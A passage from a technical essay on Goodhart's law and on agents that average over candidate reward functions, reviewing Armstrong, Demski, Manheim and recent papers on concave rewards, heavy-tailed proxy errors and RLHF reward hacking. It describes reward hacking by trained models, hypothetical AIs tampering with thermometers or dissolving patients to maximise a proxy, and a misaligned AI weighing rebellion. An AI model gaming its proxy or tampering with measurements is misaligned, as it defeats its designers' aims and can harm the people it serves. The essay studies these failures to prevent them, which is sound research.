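When the candidate goals are almost equally likely, even Armstrong's very mild curve produces an almost equal split. When one is twice as likely as the other, the split depends heavily on how fast the returns diminish. An agent that knows only that returns diminish could still neglect the less likely goal almost completely.

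With a reward of 1/*n*, each candidate's share of the time matches its probability. Demski mentions a rule that gives the same split in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The agent raises each candidate's score to the power of its probability, multiplies the results, and maximises the product. Under this rule, the original robot, with its linear rewards, would spend 50.1% of its rewarded turns on the left. A score of zero on any candidate makes the product zero, so the agent never sacrifices one entirely. Demski expected the rule to have other problems. One is that if a candidate scores zero whatever the agent does, the product is zero for every option, however improbable that candidate is, and the rule can't rank them.

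Diminishing returns also weaken Armstrong's ex ante argument for committing to one goal. If value is the square root of the share of the robot's time, a guaranteed 45% share is worth 0.67, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth only 0.5. The right-maximiser would therefore choose sharing even before it knew which candidate was favoured.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. The aim is for a misaligned AI to prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

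### Learning the curve

A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that an agent could infer the exact shape of the diminishing-returns curve. The commenter expected a wrong rate to cause slightly milder versions of the problems that come from ignoring diminishing returns altogether, and added that averaging over several possible curves might not help, because the slowest to diminish would probably dominate. Armstrong replied, "Renormalise those, so that slowly diminishing returns don't dominate."

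The reply works in a simple case. Suppose a robot has 10,000 turns to divide between two equally likely goals. The first goal is worth 1 for every turn spent on it, and the second is worth the square root of the number of turns spent on it. Without rescaling, the robot spends at most one turn on the second goal. If it rescales both goals so that spending all 10,000 turns on either is worth 1, it spends 2,500 turns on the second goal and reaches half of that goal's maximum value.

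But the robot has to know how many turns it will have. If it uses that same scale and then gets a million turns, the second goal still gets 2,500, now only 5% of its maximum. Normalisation therefore replaces part of the uncertainty about the curve with uncertainty about the agent's future resources.

### Diminishing returns across many variables

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows with a model that diminishing returns in each variable may not be enough. The model has five known variables and 1,000 possible ones, of which 100 matter. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and each variable's value is the square root of what the agent spends on it.

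| What the agent maximises | Spending on each known variable | Spending on each possible variable |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known variables | 200 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 that matter | 66.7 | 0.67 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | About 1 | About 1 |

The first row shows ordinary Goodharting. In the second row, the agent spends in proportion to the square of each variable's probability of mattering, so a known variable gets 100 times as much as one with a one-in-ten chance. Two-thirds of the budget goes to the possible variables, and the expected average is 73% higher than under the first policy.

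This agent still neglects variables that take more of its budget to raise. If a few of the possible variables take 40 times as much, it raises them to a value of only about 0.02, compared with 0.82 for the other possible variables. Armstrong thought this was inadequate because human value is fragile and some of the neglected variables probably matter. He replaced the average with the minimum. If all variables take the same amount of budget to raise, the agent then spreads its budget evenly, but each known variable falls from about 8.2 to about 1.

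Returns diminish at the same rate in the second and third rows, but a gain in one variable can make up for a loss in another when the agent maximises an average and not when it maximises a minimum. Armstrong's fourth condition therefore has to cover both how quickly returns on each part of a goal diminish and how the parts combine. He later told Demski that he expects the best utility function to look like a "smoothmin" of some of the relevant features, which is a softened minimum where the lowest scores count most but the others still count.

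*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* builds such distinctions into the mixture by sorting variables into three kinds. Some add value roughly linearly. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary, and if a necessary variable goes negative, all the linear value is lost. The third kind, which includes suffering, brings a penalty that grows exponentially as the variable becomes more negative.

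Suppose 10 out of 100 variables are necessary, but the agent doesn't know which. Letting one of the 100 go negative destroys the linear value in a tenth of the candidate functions. The agent will therefore do it only if the total linear value rises by more than about 11%.

Designers can include a sound reason for caution in an ordinary average by estimating how bad the feared outcome would be, so that the agent weighs that against what it would gain. Armstrong describes the general argument as not fully proven, and a commenter's example of landmines placed by an opponent is a possible exception. The approach also requires designers to put each variable in the right category. Treating a necessary variable as merely valuable brings the Goodhart problem back, because the agent may give it up for a large enough gain elsewhere.

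### Options that serve or harm both goals

An agent may have reason to compromise even if its rewards are linear. Armstrong adds two hybrid squares to the original row. One gives 0.7 per turn under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right, and the other reverses these numbers. With the original probabilities, the first hybrid has an expected reward of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.6002 per turn, compared with 0.501 for the left square. The robot therefore goes to the first hybrid and stays there, which earns 0.5 per turn under the less likely candidate instead of nothing.

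If *p* is the left candidate's probability, the first hybrid gives 0.5 + 0.2*p*. This exceeds *p* when *p* is below 0.625 and beats the other hybrid when *p* is above 0.5, so the robot compromises between those values. Above 0.625 it returns to the left square, and the right candidate gets nothing again.

Demski's AI, which is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples, faces the same choice if it can make "stapleclips", which serve as both. With even odds, stapleclips are better only if each takes less than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple. At odds of 9 to 1, they are better only if each takes less than about 11% more material.

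In the same discussion, Demski questions whether the overlap between plausible candidates would preserve good compromises under strong optimisation. The candidates' scores are similar mainly for plans like those people have given feedback on. The scores differ more for unfamiliar plans, and there are many more of those to search, so the plan with the highest expected score may be a strange one that scores terribly under a few candidates.

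In Armstrong's last pair of squares, the goals are antagonistic. One square gives 1.5 under the left candidate and −0.1 under the right, and the other square gives the reverse. The robot chooses the first square, for an expected reward of 0.7016, although this scores lower under the right candidate than doing nothing. A right-maximiser would still have accepted this in advance, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7.

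Armstrong originally called such cases "negative-sum". A commenter pointed out that the antagonistic rewards add up to 1.4, whereas the hybrid's add up to 1.2, and that no choice of baseline reverses the order. The commenter proposed "negative min", meaning that the worst-off candidate ends up below the default. Armstrong agreed that his wording was wrong and revised the post.

His replies also distinguish two kinds of conflict between rewards. In the weaker kind, raising one reward makes it harder to raise the other from a fixed budget. In the stronger kind, raising one lowers the other. He says diminishing returns reduce the harm from the weaker kind but cannot solve the stronger. His example of strong conflict is between keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to preventing suffering.

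### Rounded and flat boundaries

Armstrong summarises these cases by the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where no candidate's score can be raised without lowering another's. If the boundary is rounded, a middle outcome scores well on every candidate, and small errors have small effects. Middle outcomes on a flat boundary are mixtures of the extremes, and a small error can send the agent from one extreme to the other.

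Suppose a robot divides its time between two goals and loses none travelling between them. If the rewards are linear, the two scores always add up to 1, and the boundary is a straight line. A robot that maximises the mixture jumps from one end of this line to the other as the left candidate's probability passes 50%.

If each score is instead the square root of the time spent, the boundary is a quarter circle. At a probability of 50.1%, the left and right goals score 0.709 and 0.706. At 60% they score 0.83 and 0.55, and at 90% the right goal still scores 0.11. A robot that wrongly assumed linear rewards would spend all its time on the left at 50.1%, and its expected score would be 0.501 instead of the optimal 0.707.

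A commenter on the post concluded that, in general, extreme policies require strong beliefs where the boundary is rounded, but only moderate beliefs where it is flat or curves inwards. The commenter expected real boundaries to have both kinds of region, and thought the rounded ones would usually stop the agent from devoting itself entirely to one goal.

### Experiments with concave and bounded rewards

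*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes tests of whether AI systems can follow goals of this shape. In its small grid worlds, an agent needs food and drink and can also collect gold and silver. Food and drink are homeostatic goals, so the agent is penalised for too much as well as too little. Gold and silver have no upper limit, but the agent must collect both to score well. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions, and that balancing several goals further protects against Goodhart's law.

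*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests language models on a text version, with ten runs of 100 steps each for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, the model distributes up to 10 units per step between two totals that start at 110 and 120. The reward for adding to a total is logarithmic, so it shrinks as the total grows, and imbalance between the totals incurs a penalty.

Both models tended to concentrate on one total. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits but gave everything to the first total from the eleventh step on. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, while an even division would have produced about 615 each. The last 10 units produced a reward of about 0.9, but would have produced 6.3 if added to the second total. By then the imbalance penalty had reached about 460 per step. A hint about the need for balance improved performance but did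 not eliminate the failures.

The experiment used two small models from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs without overall failure rates. The models also did not take an available action that would have earned more reward. Armstrong's argument is about agents that maximise the reward they are given, so this experiment tests one of his assumptions, not his conclusion.

Bounded rewards have had clearer success in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write responses that a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores highly. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract a reference response's score from the score of the model's response and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to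 the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and had another AI compare its responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the model trained on sigmoid rewards won 70.81% of the comparisons, adjusted for length. With unshaped rewards it won 0.1%, because it had learned to exploit the scoring model. Rescaling rewards linearly between the lowest and highest scores seen so far gave 66.98%, so the S-shape may account for little of the gain.

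In further tests on four base models, the sigmoid prevented a decline or collapse in three but had little effect on Qwen3-4B-Base, which was stable without it. Fu and colleagues found a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a training run. The main benefit was that quality stayed high for longer, which made the exact stopping point less important. The sigmoid always rises with the score, so it doesn't change how the proxy ranks responses. It weakens the incentive to pursue very high scores but adds no information about what people value.

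A bounded reward can also fail even when the best policy under it is harmless. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned a reward for reaching the goal and a further reward, totalling at most 0.75 per episode, for relieving simulated needs. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75, so abandoning the task was never optimal.

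Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset their needs directly. The best policy would have used it once or twice and still reached the goal, but agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. They learned it in every run when each use carried a penalty of 0.1, but in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01.

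## Which forms of Goodhart's law the argument covers

Armstrong's argument is about an agent that must act on a list of candidate goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law are ways a proxy can fail, and only some of them come from handling such a list badly. The argument fits regressional Goodhart best and adversarial Goodhart worst.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Armstrong finds this form tractable because, when a proxy is the goal plus noise, the average candidate is close to the most likely one. A Bayesian agent allows for the noise by marking down high scores. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, an option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5, or 8 if the variance of the noise is only 1/4.

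The agent has to get these discounts right. Suppose one option scores 10 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 8 with a noise variance of 1/4. Their expected values are 5 and 6.4, so the agent should take the second. If it wrongly assumes a variance of 1/4 for both, it will take the first, expect 8, and get 5 on average.

Demski therefore argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that overcoming regressional Goodhart requires calibration. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down according to their size. Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats this form of Goodhart's law, but withdrew the claim because an agent with a poor prior can keep making the same error even as it updates on evidence. A calibrated learner would eventually notice that its estimates for the noisier options were 3 too high.

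An agent needs experience with similar options to notice this, so calibration helps much less with extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leads to states the agent has rarely or never encountered. Armstrong's normalisation deals with candidate goals that assign enormous values to strange situations, but a proxy can also fail in such situations without assigning them enormous values.

Armstrong gave an example of this in February 2020. An AI has to cure cancer, and has watched surgeons cut out growths with a scalpel. After each operation, it received a score that roughly reflected how many cancerous cells remained. It can now copy the surgeons, remove growths more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. The acid leaves no cancerous cells, so it gets the best possible score. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the acid still gets the best one.

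Armstrong proposes that the AI record which other features accompany a high score. Patients who score well tend to survive the operation, live for years afterwards and thank the surgeon. The AI then raises the score while keeping the distribution of these features about the same, which rules out the acid but allows the laser. This method also preserves features that nobody wants. Patients who live longer are more likely to develop dementia, and they pay more tax, so the AI would avoid reducing their risk of dementia and would push them to file their tax returns.

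People therefore have to tell the AI which features matter. Even then, Armstrong wants it to improve those features only until their usual connections start to break down. For example, freedom from pain normally goes with a good life, but not if someone is drugged all day. This approach relies mainly on information from people and a limit on optimisation, and little on averaging over candidate goals.

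### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart arises when designers choose a metric that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Armstrong's 2019 post does not address this form, and Demski's essay sets it aside. David Manheim, the taxonomy's co-author, offered a partial defence of mixtures in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He suggested that acting on the real cause should improve several correlated metrics at once, while tampering may improve only one.

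Suppose a hospital's AI is unsure whether its job is to improve temperature readings or blood tests. Treating an infection scores 0.8 on both. Tampering with the thermometer scores 1 on temperature and 0 on blood tests. With equal weights, treatment is worth 0.8 and tampering 0.5, so the AI treats the infection. It will tamper only if temperature has more than 80% of the weight. Armstrong's robot makes the same kind of compromise as choosing treatment when it moves to a hybrid square.

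Manheim's example is an AI whose designers think that endorphins are all people want. It might fill the universe with drugged rats. If the designers instead give endorphins half the weight and something closer to life satisfaction the other half, the AI has a reason to prefer states that score well on both, because satisfied people have endorphins too. Manheim admitted that endorphins are such a bad proxy that the AI might still fill half the universe with rats.

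The reply was that uncertainty between two goals, such as making paperclips and making staples, does not generally lead an agent to pursue both. Manheim answered that uncertainty about causes is different, because acting on the correct causal structure is more likely than acting on most others to raise all the metrics. He suggested exploring this with causal graphs but had no results to report. The idea is plausible when each metric has to be tampered with separately, but it fails if the hospital's AI can edit the database that stores both results.

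Armstrong's argument does not fit adversarial Goodhart well, because a mixture treats the unknown goal as fixed, while an opponent can respond to the agent's policy. A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* illustrated this with a vehicle crossing ground where an opponent has laid landmines, some of them duds. In a simple version, there are two roads and one mine, which has a 50% chance of exploding if driven over. If the driver thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road, each road carries a 25% risk, and the driver may as well always go left. An opponent who works this out will put the mine on the left, which raises the risk to 50%. A driver who tosses a coin to choose a road faces a 25% risk wherever the mine is.

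To find the best random strategy, the driver looks for the worst distribution of mines the opponent could choose. The commenter pointed out that this closely resembles maximising the minimum, which Armstrong rejects. Armstrong would want the driver to put any knowledge of the opponent into the mixture, but a mixture with fixed probabilities gives the driver no reason to toss the coin.

Demski had already argued that adversarial Goodhart seems to call for randomised choice. One method is quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the best one. Demski likes that greater certainty about the goal justifies a narrower selection, and suspects that unlimited optimisation is safe only if the uncertainty is described perfectly. Armstrong objects that designers have no obvious way to set the percentage. Demski accepts that game theory of this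 kind more or less falls within Bayesian reasoning, but objects that simply averaging over goals leaves it out.

### When the agent can still learn

Rohin Shah objected that an agent that can still learn about its true reward should rarely settle for the most likely goal or the average. Armstrong accepted this objection, which applies to all four forms of Goodhart's law. Another of Armstrong's examples from February 2020 shows what such an agent might do instead.

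An AI has learned to go through a maze to a red door, which was the only red object in the maze. It is now in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its goal may have been to reach a door or to reach something red, so it should visit both, in an order that depends on the layout and how probable each goal is.

Training always ended at the red door, so the AI can't tell whether the reward was for reaching the object or for each turn spent beside it. If nothing happens after it has visited both objects, the only rewards left to consider are those for staying beside one of them. It should then stay forever beside whichever object is more likely to be the rewarded one, unless it suspects diminishing returns. This is the same situation as the robot on the three squares, except that the AI has first satisfied every goal it easily could.

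Armstrong adds that if the AI could ask for clarification, perhaps by running another training example, it would give up some reward to do so. The original robot expects 0.501 per turn on the left square. If it knew the correct goal it would get 1, so an answer is worth up to 0.499 per turn. If it were already 95% sure of the goal, an answer would be worth only 0.05 per turn. Asking is most valuable when the two goals are almost equally likely, which is also when the robot's behaviour looks so arbitrary.

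The AI can also learn from people's fear of Goodhart effects. In the maze example, Armstrong says that an AI told of this fear could infer that the true reward has diminishing returns, that its learning process has given the true reward too low a probability, or that the candidate rewards are badly scaled. It could not tell from the fear alone which of these was true, so it would still have something to ask about.

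### How the errors in a proxy are distributed

Most formal work on Goodhart's law studies a simpler agent, which maximises one proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a case where this is safe. If the proxy differs from the true value by at most *ε* for every available policy, maximising it loses at most 2*ε* of true value. In the worst case, the proxy is *ε* too high for the chosen policy and *ε* too low for the best one. The error bound has to hold for every policy the agent could choose, including untested ones.

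Without such a bound, much depends on how often very large errors occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong post about regressional Goodhart, models optimisation as selecting options whose proxy score, the sum of true value and an independent error, exceeds a threshold. The error is light-tailed if large values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution.

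For example, suppose half of all options are good, with a value of 1, and half are worthless, with a value of 0. The table gives the share of good options among those that score above each threshold. The normal error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The exponential error exceeds *x* with probability *e*^(−*x*), and the power-law error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for *x* of at least 1.

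| Proxy score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

Good options are much more likely than others to get a very high score when the error is normally distributed, so strict selection picks them out. If the error follows a power law, almost every very high score comes from a huge error, and a value of 1 makes hardly any difference. In that case, the share of good options falls back towards the 50% expected from random choice as the threshold rises.

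*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states the general result. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, extreme selection achieves no more of the goal on average than no selection. If the error has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit as selection gets stronger.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between proxy and goal can become negative among the top scorers. Its results suggest that with a heavy-tailed error, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 may become counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 14%. As long as the error is independent of the goal, optimising the proxy never does worse on average than choosing at random, but it can do worse than stopping earlier.

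This protection disappears if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail when that value is lower. Extreme proxy scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies outcomes by what happens among the top scorers as the threshold rises.

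| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

By these definitions, the normal error in the earlier example is benign, and the exponential and power-law errors are both weak. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome is benign whenever the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, even if the two are correlated.

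They also give an example of the strong kind, in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be larger when the goal is lower. Here a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by about 8 when the probability of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*³, and by about 32 when it falls as 1/*x*⁵. Designers therefore need to know which options large errors occur in, as well as how often they occur.

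#### Evidence from trained systems

Designers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty may not help if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. The researchers tested two reward models, which appeared light-tailed, but expected the errors not to be independent of the goal.

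In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the useful amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Doubling it would mean going from, for example, a thousand comparisons to roughly a million. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a much larger model that stood in for human judgement. The result supports Demski's suspicion that knowing more about the goal justifies more optimisation, but only a limited amount.

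In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that optimising a proxy harder eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. Their explanation resembles Armstrong's flat Pareto boundary, in that a small change in the proxy can make the best policy jump from one extreme to another. They also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop in this setting.

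Maier, Maier and David are less hopeful about general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). They argue that developers should limit optimisation because nobody can tell in advance at what point more of it becomes harmful. The tail results support their worry, because that point depends on rare, extreme errors that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

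*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise the proxy safely. In the paper's model, a designer first fixes the proxy. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. One is an uninformed policy, chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over, which is useless but does little harm. The other is a capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward function. It would rearrange the world to maximise that function, and probably destroy most of what people value. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these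 baselines.

Their main theorem is that a proxy must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. For each outcome, there is some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these chances. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would achieve with an arbitrary reward function. It is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One comes up heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability equal to the average value under the best arbitrary reward function plus half its standard deviation.

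Dividing by *p* matters because the agent may find that it cannot reach a particular safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/*p* safe outcomes rather than one.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. The theorem's force depends on how large these numbers are, and Marklund and colleagues have much larger ones in mind. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

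The argument also assumes that the true reward depends only on outcomes, and that the range of results the agent can bring about gives no information about that reward. Its least realistic assumption is that the rewards for different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about similar ones.

A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known groups and letting the agent generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information needed would still be huge, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. Their conclusion may not hold for broad groups. If the agent could almost always reach some outcome in one large group, *p* would be close to 1 and the amount needed would fall to about *D*.

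They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that is penalised for departing from the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation at which this agent does better than any uninformed policy. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It establishes that a suitable level exists but does not give designers a way to find it.

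#### What this means for Armstrong's agent

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that maximises a fixed proxy, while Armstrong's agent averages over many candidate reward functions. Averaging alone does not exempt Armstrong's agent from their main theorem, because a Bayesian mixture is itself a single reward function. The theorem's proof covers this case by replacing the proxy with the average true reward given everything the proxy conveys. Maximising this average does at least as well as maximising the proxy, and the proof shows that the same bound applies.

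This is puzzling, because an agent that maximises the correct expected reward could choose an uninformed policy, so it should not expect to do worse than one. The explanation seems to be that the average in the proof uses only what the designer conveyed and ignores what the environment reveals about the true reward. This is an inference from the paper's definitions, not one of its results.

Suppose only 1% of attainable outcomes are safe, but 90% of policies lead to a safe one. The designer's message raises the chance that one particular outcome is safe to 5%. An agent that relies on the message alone aims for that outcome, because it still gives every other outcome a 1% chance of being safe. An agent that also considers how policies lead to outcomes knows that a policy chosen at random has a 90% chance of being safe. It will switch to another policy only if it expects that policy to be better.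 Averaged over everything it might learn, it does at least as well as the best policy it could have chosen without learning anything.

The second agent has the kind of knowledge expressed by the inequality in Armstrong's nail factory example, where a default policy was known to beat maximising the proxy. Its advantage also depends on its probabilities being correct. Demski grants that maximising expected value is best for an agent whose probabilities are objectively right, but doubts that any real agent will have such probabilities.

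Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent continue to learn about people's preferences after deployment. It could get feedback from the designer on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its environment what the designer wants. They leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe, and their theorems do not cover such an agent.
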